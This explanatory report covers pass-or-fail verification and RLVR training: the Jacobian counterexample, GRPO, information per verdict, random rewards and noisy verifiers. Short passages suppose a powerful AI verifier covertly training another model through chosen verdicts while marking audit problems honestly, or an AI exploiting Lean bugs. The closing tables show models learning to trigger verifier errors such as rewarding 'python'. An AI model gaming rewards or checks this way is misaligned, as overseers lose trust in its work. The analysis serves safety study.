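The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which you can confirm with a page of algebra or a moment on a computer. The map also sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), which you can check using only arithmetic with fractions. Since two inputs give the same output, the conjecture is false in three dimensions and therefore in every higher dimension, though it remains open in two.

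Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) concludes that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find the map, because the map must satisfy far more conditions than it has coefficients to adjust. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one (the post prints 1,299, an arithmetic error), and all of them must vanish. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients, so the three that make up the map have 360. In terms of the formula for a perfect verifier, p for a random generator is so close to zero that no practical N would help.

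The check let people agree quickly, without months of refereeing, that a famous open problem had been settled. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) date their machine-checked version to 20 July, the day of the announcement, and note that others had published checks in Lean that same day.

The generator's and the checker's contributions can't be added up as shares of the result. By the measure from the first section, a perfect verdict that a proof is right adds 98 points of confidence if the proof was 2% likely to be right, but only 5 if it was 95% likely. A final check therefore adds less to each paper as the generator improves, though it may still save more work in total because there are more papers to referee. Tao's essay mentions dozens of AI-written proofs submitted to a database of Erdős problems, many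 of which no expert had volunteered to vouch for.

In all of these cases, a powerful AI wrote the candidate answers freely, and a simple program that nobody suspects of scheming checked them. A low-bandwidth oracle reverses these roles. People or weaker models supply the candidates, and the powerful AI, limited to short answers, checks them. The mathematics results of 2026 are excellent evidence that reliable checking is valuable when the candidates are good, but little evidence that a powerful AI could do the same work through checking alone.

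The Jacobian map is a partial exception because it can be written in fewer than 100 symbols, or a few hundred bits. An oracle could spell it out in a few hundred yes/no answers, and the user could then check the result without trusting any of the answers. This is about as much information as a sentence or two of ordinary model output, which is far above a 5-bit limit but far less than a 13-million-line proof contains.

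### What a bare "true" or "false" would have been worth

If Alpöge had announced only the word "false", on an AI's authority and with no map, mathematicians would have had no particular reason to believe it. A proof checker could solve this problem even for a confined AI. The AI would write its proof inside the box, Lean would check it there, and only the verdict would leave. Users would then have to trust Lean and the formal statement instead of the AI. They would still have to worry about bugs in Lean, since an AI trying to get a false proof accepted would have a reason to look for them.

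With a trustworthy verdict, mathematicians would know whether to try to prove the conjecture or refute it. If they had been dividing their effort equally between the two, the verdict would save about half of the remaining effort. It would save more if most of them had been working on the wrong side, and very little if most had been on the right one. Even the largest of these savings would be worth much less than the map, which ended the search.

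Many mathematicians would put the value even lower, because they don't regard the answer as the main product. In the September 2026 declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They warn that mass-producing "true/false" statements ever faster could harm the subject. They were complaining about AI systems that publish proofs, often in a rush and without a proper explanation, but the complaint applies even more strongly to a system that publishes only verdicts.

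Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who don't understand a subject usually can't work out what they most need to know, so the question they put to a mathematician is unlikely to be the one whose answer would help them most. This problem should matter outside mathematics too, and it would also affect questions put to an oracle. A yes or no gives the user little chance to notice that the question was a poor one. Cohn's example of a result without understanding is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture. Even if the proof is valid, Cohn argues, it has had little of the impact it should have had, because other mathematicians haven't been able to follow it.

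Not everyone accepts the medallists' order of priorities. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, says that mathematicians fall along a spectrum, from those who value understanding as a means of solving problems to those who value problems as a means of understanding. A bare verdict gives neither group much, because it provides neither a solution nor an explanation. Gowers also recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11. The attempt failed, but it led to a discovery about the differences between successive powers that made later lessons on polynomials much easier to understand. Being told that the theorem was true would not have led to that discovery.

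The best defence of AI proofs doesn't apply to bare verdicts either. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies to the medallists that a community of mathematicians can interpret an AI's work after the fact, as it already does with difficult human work. The Jacobian counterexample supports this. In a post a day after the announcement, Tao built the map by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, a simple operation, but left one coincidence without a satisfying explanation. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, took a different route and could explain which terms appear in the map, but not their coefficients. All of them started from the map, and would have had nothing to interpret if they had been given only the word "false".

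A published proof doesn't guarantee that people understand it. Tao divides the work on a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. Formal checking speeds up only verification, and AI already produces proofs faster than people can take them in. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) points out that a library of checked proofs maintained by AI agents grows faster than anyone can read it, and that it isn't clear what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read. For most people, an unread proof in such a library is about as useful as a trustworthy answer of "true", although someone can still go back and read the proof.

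A bare "true" is most useful where people have already built on the answer. Mathematicians have published many theorems that assume some unproved conjecture, and a trustworthy "true" would make all the theorems that rest on that conjecture unconditional at once, even if nobody understood why it holds. If the answer were "false", people would know not to rely on those results, but they would still have to find out where the conjecture fails.

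## Pass-or-fail rewards in reasoning training

Using a verdict to choose among a model's answers doesn't change the model, and the next problem needs a new batch of attempts. Developers also use verdicts to train the model. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries things and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) takes the reward from a verifier, such as a program that compares a final answer with an answer key or runs tests on code.

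### One training step

The usual algorithm is *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), and *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes RLVR as "predominantly implemented via" it. One step goes like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at each problem in a batch.
2. The verifier marks each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
3. The algorithm standardises the marks within each problem's group of attempts. If r is an attempt's mark, its *advantage* is A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).
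4. The algorithm adjusts the weights. Tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, tokens in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely, and a larger advantage gives a stronger push.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each fail gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt had passed, it would have got +2.65 and the seven fails −0.38 each, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

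If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every mark equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a clever argument ends in an arithmetic slip, the update makes both the argument and the slip less likely. The update also makes a blunder more likely if the attempt still reaches the right answer. These errors in the updates average out only over many attempts.

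### From DeepSeek-R1 to standard practice

RLVR became widely known through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), the model could earn two yes/no rewards on mathematics, code and logic problems, one for a correct final answer and one for using the required format. Neither reward depended on the reasoning before the answer, yet the model learned to check and reconsider its own work, and it did better on complex problems than versions trained only on worked examples.

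By 2026 the method was routine. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this kind of training central to the reasoning systems of 2024 to 2026, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among the methods developers often use to fine-tune models. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standard way to turn a pretrained model into a strong mathematical reasoner. These are researchers' descriptions rather than counts, and the leading companies publish little about how they train. A chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, is one of the few public hints, suggesting that the company had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

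### How much information the verdicts carry

If a share p of attempts pass, each verdict carries at most H(p) bits, where H is the binary entropy from the first section. The limit is 0.81 bits when a quarter of the attempts pass.

A run of 100 steps, with 128 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, uses 204,800 verdicts. These carry at most 204,800 bits, or about 26 kilobytes. At 17 bits per token, that equals about 12,000 tokens of ordinary model output. If 10% of attempts pass, the limit falls to 12 kilobytes.

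Serious training runs use more verdicts, but these still add up to little data. *LoRA Without Regret*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a mathematics run with about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 verdicts. The post also counts the verdicts for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained without worked examples. That training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of 5.3 million verdicts. They carry at most 666 kilobytes, less than many phone photos.

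Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, provides far more information than RLVR for the same computation. The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A model can learn up to 16 bits from each token at the start of pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. In RLVR the model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets a single verdict, so it learns less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an attempt takes about a million tokens, so the model gets less than one bit per million tokens.

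These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A model may not learn everything in its training text, and much of that text, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, isn't worth learning. Partial credit could also give the model more than one bit per attempt.

When pass rates are low, pass-or-fail rewards provide even less information relative to showing the model the correct answer. Suppose a model has to produce one correct word and does so with probability p. Showing it the word provides log2(1/p) bits, while marking its guess right or wrong provides H(p) bits on average, where H is the binary entropy function.

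| Chance of a correct guess | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |

If each tenfold improvement in p takes about the same amount of computation, a model that starts with p at 1 in 100,000 gets almost no information from verdicts for most of its training, until it is already fairly good.

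### Few bits, but relevant ones

RLVR can be very fast, even though this accounting implies it should be very slow. In one experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 500 steps of RLVR raised a model's accuracy on simple arithmetic problems from 2.5% to 82% on average.

The most convincing explanation for why pass-or-fail rewards work is that they carry little information, but nearly all of it is relevant. The reward depends only on whether the model solved the problem, while in pretraining the model learns to predict every word, and most words have little to do with solving a given problem.

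*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions. A worked solution mixes essential steps with incidental phrasing, and the model can't distinguish them, so it tries to learn both. In RLVR, incidental phrasing appears in both passing and failing attempts, so its effects tend to cancel over many attempts. Habits that lead to correct answers appear more often in passing attempts, so their effects accumulate.

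This argument explains how a few bits can improve a skill the model already has, but it doesn't suggest that they could teach a model English. Ord suspects that RLVR also produces large improvements on the tasks developers chose and few others. The mathematics results of 2026 can't show whether this is true, because mathematics is one of the subjects where verifiers are easiest to build.

### Thirteen trainable numbers

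Morris and colleagues tested how little a model needs to change. They froze all 7.6 billion parameters (individual weights) of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and added a small correction to each weight matrix W:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and capture its strongest components. The matrices P₁ to Pₙ are random and stay fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vₙ, which different layers can share. The best-known version uses 13 of these numbers for the entire model, and at 16 bits each they take up 26 bytes.

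With those 13 numbers, RLVR raised accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers it reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. That comparison may somewhat overstate RLVR's advantage, because the fine-tuned models learned from solutions they hadn't written, and Morris and colleagues note that training on a model's own outputs might work differently.

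The starting figure is also uncertain. Elsewhere the paper gives 88.2% for the same untrained model, perhaps because of a different prompt, which would make the gain from training 13 numbers only 3.6 points. Harder problems provide better evidence. Across six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 40.3% before training, 50.1% after training 13 numbers and 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion. Training 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the full improvement, and training 196 produced 87% of it.

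The GSM8K run made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, which produced 90,000 verdicts. Everything the model learned from them fits into 208 bits. Someone with the original model and the fixed matrices could therefore get the whole improvement from 208 yes/no answers, given by a source that already had the 13 numbers. This is much more improvement per answer than Haiku got from its ten questions, but it also raises a safety concern, because a message of only 26 bytes can change how a model behaves on every problem it sees.

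The result may be weaker in other subjects and models. All of the tests were in mathematics, and Meta's Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well. Smaller models also needed more than larger ones. Thinking Machines found that training about 3 million parameters of a Llama model worked as well as training all 8 billion, so small updates can work outside Qwen, although 3 million is still far more than 13.

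Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and learns a different style, such as writing longer solutions. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. RLVR raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated solutions with the original model, but used the RLVR-trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token. The substitutions changed about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the full gain. They also nearly doubled the length of the solutions.

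The trained model usually began its solutions with "Alright". Forcing the untrained model to begin with that word, then letting it write the rest itself, raised accuracy to 13.2%. That single token, which takes about 17 bits to specify, produced about a third of the gain. But Zhang and colleagues learned which word to use, and where to replace the others, from a model that had already been trained with RLVR.

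### New abilities or more reliable ones

If such small changes are enough, RLVR may only make a model more reliable at things it could already do. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. If training raises that success rate to 60%, pass@1 rises sharply but pass@256 hardly changes. A large rise in pass@256 would suggest that the model can now solve problems it couldn't solve before.

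By this test, ordinary RLVR mostly adds reliability. Cai and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Yue and others in which RLVR raised pass@1 but often failed to raise pass@k when k was large, and sometimes lowered it. In Cai and colleagues' own experiments with five models, ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by half a percentage point. Such losses probably occur because a trained model's attempts resemble each other more, so some rare solutions disappear. The hybrid model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which kept most of the untrained model's variety, solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the fully trained model.

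*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) shows more directly what RLVR can do with existing skills. The researchers invented a form of arithmetic with scrambled symbols to control which methods a small model knew. In some problems, the model had to apply a series of operations to a starting number and find the result. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The researchers taught some models to work forwards, some to work backwards and some to do either, all on problems with two to five operations. They then trained the models with RLVR on problems with six to nine operations.

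Models that could use only the forward method levelled off at about 60% accuracy, and those that could use only the backward method at about 50%. Models that could use both reached at least 95%, because they learned which method suited which problem. RLVR also made the models better at applying a known method to longer problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues never saw a model develop a new method, although this is probably less likely to happen with a small model and a short training run.

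*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), however, reviews several studies in which RLVR seems to have extended what models can do. In one, ProRL, researchers trained a model for much longer than usual and reported solutions that sampling from the original model didn't produce, with the largest gains on problems where the original model had struggled. In another, researchers gave extra reward for correct proofs to which the model assigned a low probability, and the model then proved more theorems over many attempts.

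Pass@k can also make an untrained model look more capable than it is. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Tu and colleagues cite work that counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and RLVR often shows larger gains on that measure.

RLVR also does more than increase the probability of a model's likeliest outputs. Zhang and colleagues tried to do that without training, by changing the sampling method. Scores rose two to four points on easier problems but did not improve consistently on AIME.

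Win-or-lose rewards can produce new abilities in other settings. Oxford AIGI points to DeepMind's Go programs, which became much stronger than any human player. They learned largely by playing against versions of themselves, which kept their win rate near 50%. At that rate, the result of each game provides close to the maximum of one bit of information. The programs also played an enormous number of games, and Go is a much narrower task than research or programming.

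Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the original models by adding worked solutions to the pass-or-fail rewards. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve and had a teacher model write out solutions. The model learned from those solutions before RLVR resumed. These few dozen examples helped it solve problems that it couldn't solve with ordinary RLVR alone.

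A typical RLVR run seems to make existing skills more reliable and combine them better, while longer or better-designed training can extend them. The difference between improving skills and extending them matters less for long tasks, where more reliable steps can look like a new ability to someone who sees only finished tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 50-step task without a mistake about once in 200 tries, but at 99% per step it will succeed 61% of the time.

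Several well-known reported gains shrank or disappeared when Tu and colleagues compared models with the same number of attempts, the same prompts and the same version of each test. They also found that reasoning models leave fewer questions unanswered. On one set of factual questions, DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 81, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3, which had less reasoning training. A plain pass-or-fail reward encourages this, because "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer. But it can't be the only cause, since supervised training on worked reasoning had a similar effect in other models.

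### Training with random rewards

Training can improve a model's accuracy even when the rewards don't favor correct answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, after training with random rewards. The model gained 29.1 points when rewarded for correct answers and about 24 when rewarded for wrong ones.

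Random rewards provide a baseline for measuring how much correct verdicts contribute. On this model and test, correct verdicts added only 7.7 points over that baseline, about a quarter of the apparent gain.

The effect depends heavily on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer and harder test.

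One explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that such contamination makes the results unreliable, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training makes the model switch to recalling memorised answers.

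Another possible explanation is that the model started from an artificially low score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post by the same group as *Spurious Rewards*, reports that a meaningless prompt improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over its default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize such studies more broadly. They argue that if reinforcement learning really improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with a good ordinary prompt.

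Shao and colleagues attribute this to *clipping*, a detail of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so training strengthens the model's existing habits. One of this model's habits was to reason by writing computer code, which happened to work well.

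Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping makes a model more predictable, but find that this alone doesn't improve the model. They suggest that random rewards do less harm to a strong model because it writes fewer wrong answers that the rewards could reinforce by accident.

The newest experiments suggest the model's earlier training matters more than any of these accounts implied. Mao and colleagues took copies of the open model OLMo-2 7B saved at different points in its development, and trained each one with correct rewards and with random ones. They generated new arithmetic problems, so the model can't have memorised the answers. The table shows average gains in percentage points, with the Qwen result for comparison.

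| Starting model | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, early in pretraining | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| OLMo-2, end of pretraining | +79.5 | +4.3 | +75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | +29.1 | +21.4 | +7.7 |

The same kind of verdict produced no gain in one model, a gain of 75 points in another and a gain of 8 in a third. Shortly after pretraining, OLMo-2 began *mid-training*, a stage with more carefully chosen and task-focused text. Early in that stage, random rewards suddenly produced an average gain of 26.8 points. But the effect was erratic. Four of the eight runs accounted for most of the gain, and at other points in mid-training, random rewards lowered accuracy by up to 11.8 points.

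Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement must come from somewhere else, and part of it came from the prompts. When they replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in one run. When they removed the instruction too, no run got above 23%. The 68.5% figure is the best of 32 runs, and picking the best run requires correct answers and takes five bits of information. Only the averages therefore show what training can do with no information about correctness.

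### Why the model has to be capable already

With GRPO, a model can learn from a problem only if some attempts pass and others fail, so a group in which every attempt fails wastes computation. If the model has probability p of solving the problem on each attempt, the chance that all eight attempts in a group fail is (1 − p)^8. This is 10% when p is 25%, 85% when p is 2%, and over 99% when p is 0.1%.

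This explains why correct rewards did so little for OLMo-2 early in pretraining. But the starting success rate doesn't fully predict how much a model will improve. Mao and colleagues found two saved copies of the model that both solved 3.5% of the problems. After training with correct rewards, the best run from one copy reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%. The second copy evidently had useful skills that weren't reflected in its starting score.

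Developers can raise the success rate before RLVR begins, for example by training on text that resembles the target tasks, and can then order the problems from easy to hard. But pretraining contributes the most to the success rate. OLMo-2 had seen about 3.9 trillion tokens by the end of pretraining. At Ord's figure of 3 bits per token, it could have learned up to about 1.5 terabytes of information from that text. The verdicts in the 100-step run described earlier add at most 26 kilobytes, about 60 million times less.

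### How narrow the channel really is

Each RLVR verdict is a single bit, but a whole training run uses far more than a few bits. In the first section's oracle example, the users considered a 5-bit message safe. Even the 100-step run used about 40,000 times as many bits as that message, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about a million times as many.

Today the verifier is usually a simple program. It can make mistakes, but it has no aims of its own, so it won't use its verdicts to send a hidden message. If a powerful AI marked the attempts instead, it might choose which ones to pass so as to gradually train the other model to behave in ways that serve its own aims. Its users would find this hard to detect, because each verdict might look reasonable and the combined effect would be hidden in the trained model's weights.

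Users could check a sample of the verdicts against known answers, but an AI that recognised those problems could mark them honestly and cheat on the rest. Users could also limit how much training can change the model. If only 13 numbers can change, the AI can transmit at most 208 bits to the trained model, however many verdicts it gives. That is much less than 26 kilobytes, and Morris and colleagues' results suggest that training would still provide much of its benefit, at least in mathematics. But 208 bits still allow 2^208 different versions of the model, far too many for anyone to test.

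## What happens when the pass-or-fail check is wrong

Even the simple programs used as verifiers in RLVR make mistakes. A verifier may reject a correct answer because the model wrote 1/2 and the answer key has 0.5, or it may pass code with a bug that the tests don't catch. Training then makes the model slightly less likely to repeat the correct answer and slightly more likely to repeat the bug.

### How errors enter the reward

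Suppose 30% of a model's attempts are correct, and the verifier passes 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones. Correct attempts that pass make up 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of the total, and wrong attempts that pass make up 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. So 41% of attempts pass, and about a third of those are wrong.

Someone who picked a passing answer at random would therefore be wrong a third of the time. Training is less affected, because GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group and works as long as correct attempts get higher marks on average than wrong ones. Here the average mark is 0.9 for correct attempts, 0.2 for wrong ones and 0.41 overall. Dividing by the standard deviation of the marks, which is 0.49, gives an average advantage of about +1.0 for a correct attempt and −0.43 for a wrong one. With a perfect verifier they would be +1.53 and −0.65. The noisy verifier still moves the model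 in the right direction, but the average advantages are only about two-thirds as large.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares using a verifier to train a model with using it to select among the model's answers. The experiments used grade-school word problems and a model of about a billion parameters. Training kept nearly all of its possible gain at levels of verifier noise that eliminated most of the gain from selection.

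### Youden's index

The difference between 0.9 and 0.2 in the example is called *Youden's index*:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a verifier that passes wrong answers more often than correct ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for GRPO. They follow w, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that are wrong. In the simplest version of their model, w changes at the rate

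−η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong attempts die out. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, wrong attempts take over. Noise in a verifier with a positive J would then affect only how long training takes. By their estimate, J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

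The analysis assumes that the chance of the check being wrong depends only on whether the attempt is correct. Under that assumption, all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, so the model cannot learn which ones do.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly flipping some of the verifier's pass-or-fail marks. Each result is the average of five runs.

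| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The untrained model solved 12.8%. The verifier from the example above (second row) produced 73% of the gain that a perfect verifier did. The sign of J predicts the direction of every result. But all the runs stopped after two passes through the problems, so they can't show whether the runs with noisy verifiers would have caught up.

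### Whether more computation closes the gap

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested whether more computation can make up for a verifier that makes mistakes. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with every combination of false-positive and false-negative rates from 0% to 50%, using 8, 16 or 32 attempts per problem. More attempts helped at every noise level. For the larger model, they estimate from a fitted equation that going from 8 to 32 attempts adds about 7 points. But runs without verifier errors also improved, so the noisy runs stayed behind. They conclude that computation can't replace a good verifier.

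In the paper's appendix, however, the larger model did better with 64 attempts per problem and both error rates at 30% than with four attempts and no errors. More computation did make up for the noise here, but it took 16 times as many attempts.

The experiment is also an imperfect test of the theory. Mitsuhashi and colleagues varied the number of attempts per problem, while the theory mainly concerns the number of training steps. They also penalised the model for moving away from its starting point, as developers often do. Rad and colleagues' equations predict that a noisy verifier then leads to a worse final result, because noise weakens the push towards correct answers and the penalty balances it sooner. Developers who train with this penalty, or on a fixed budget, can expect noise to reduce accuracy somewhat.

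The harm from a wrong check can be small. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on the short Python problems of MBPP. When they flipped the marks of 20% of groups, the average test score late in training stayed within one point of the 0.890 reached with no flipped marks. At 30%, it fell by about two points. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse than with no flipped marks to 1.8 points better.

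Flipping every mark in a group is an unusually mild form of noise. It reverses all of the group's advantages, so at 20% noise the model gets four correct updates for each reversed one. Flipping marks on individual attempts did more damage. At 10% noise, the best score was 0.864 with individual flips, 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.900 without noise, though only two runs used individual flips.

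Groups in which all eight attempts fail probably explain part of the difference. If all eight marks flip to passes together, they are still equal, so the model still learns nothing from them. But if each mark has a separate 10% chance of flipping, there is a 57% chance that at least one failed attempt is marked as a pass. GRPO reinforces a lone pass especially strongly, so when only one mark flips, the model is heavily rewarded for a random failed attempt.

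Real errors fall between these two patterns. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined about 25,000 groups of eight attempts at mathematics problems by a small Qwen model. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts gave about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones. One cause is that a model tends to write all its answers to a problem in the same form, so a verifier that can't read that form rejects them all. Differences in difficulty between problems may also explain some of the correlation.

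Tolerance to noise also varies between models in ways that J doesn't predict. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4.

### False positives compared with false negatives

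Researchers disagree about which kind of error does more harm. Four experiments allow a direct comparison because they introduced each kind separately, at random and at the same rate. One is Rad and colleagues' experiment above. Another is in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), which reports a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average scores on six benchmarks. The other two are in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), for which Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two models to add and subtract long decimals.

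| Experiment | Error rate | No errors | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 70% | 20.8 | 16.0 | 14.6 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity*, 1.5B model | 10% | 48.4 | 47.8 | 46.8 |
| Egashira and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 50% | 85.6 | 84.1 | 82.2 |
| Egashira and colleagues, OLMo3-7B | 50% | 93.5 | 80.0 | 87.4 |

False positives did more harm in three of the four. Rad and colleagues' formula suggests one reason why the more harmful kind of error can vary. For a given J, the push towards correct answers is stronger when σ is small, as it is when nearly all attempts get the same mark. If a model rarely succeeds, false negatives make passes even rarer, so σ shrinks and each genuine pass gets a large advantage. False positives raise σ by bringing the pass rate closer to half, and they mix wrong answers in with the genuine passes. At the 12.8% success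 rate where Rad and colleagues' model started, the push was more than twice as strong with the false negatives as with the false positives. The two are equally harmful when the model succeeds half the time, and false negatives are worse when it succeeds more often.

Rad and colleagues explain their result differently, connecting it to their finding that, late in training, the error rate falls faster if there are no false negatives. But that finding implies that false negatives are the worse kind of error late in training, which is the opposite of what they observed.

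The success rate can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-1.7B also finished well above 50% and false positives still hurt its performance more. Most of the differences are a few points, and some may be due to chance.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude the opposite, that false negatives do more harm, but their fitted equations barely support this. For the larger model, the equation predicts that final accuracy with 30% false positives would be within a point of final accuracy with 30% false negatives. It also predicts that both would be about 8 points higher than with a perfect verifier, which probably reflects a poorly fitting curve more than a real benefit. For the smaller model, the equation predicts that 30% false positives would lower accuracy by 6 points and 30% false negatives by 2.

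Plesner and colleagues say in the current version of their paper that its design can't show that precision matters more than catching every correct answer. The paper has a reputation for showing this, and *Checking the Checkers* cites it as advice to prioritise precision. In the relevant test, the verifier randomly flipped the marks on either all of a group's correct attempts or none of them, and did the same separately for the wrong ones. If it flipped only one of the two sets, every attempt got the same mark and the model learned nothing from the group. If it flipped both, the advantages reversed. Swapping the two error rates leaves the chances of these outcomes unchanged, so the test can't distinguish the two kinds of error.

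### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Whether a verifier rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones matters much more when it makes the same mistake every time. If it keeps rejecting the same kind of correct answer, the model learns to avoid that kind of answer, but repeated false positives let the model earn rewards without solving the problem.

Egashira and colleagues built such errors into their verifier deliberately. The table shows how many of the arithmetic problems each model solved afterwards.

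| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

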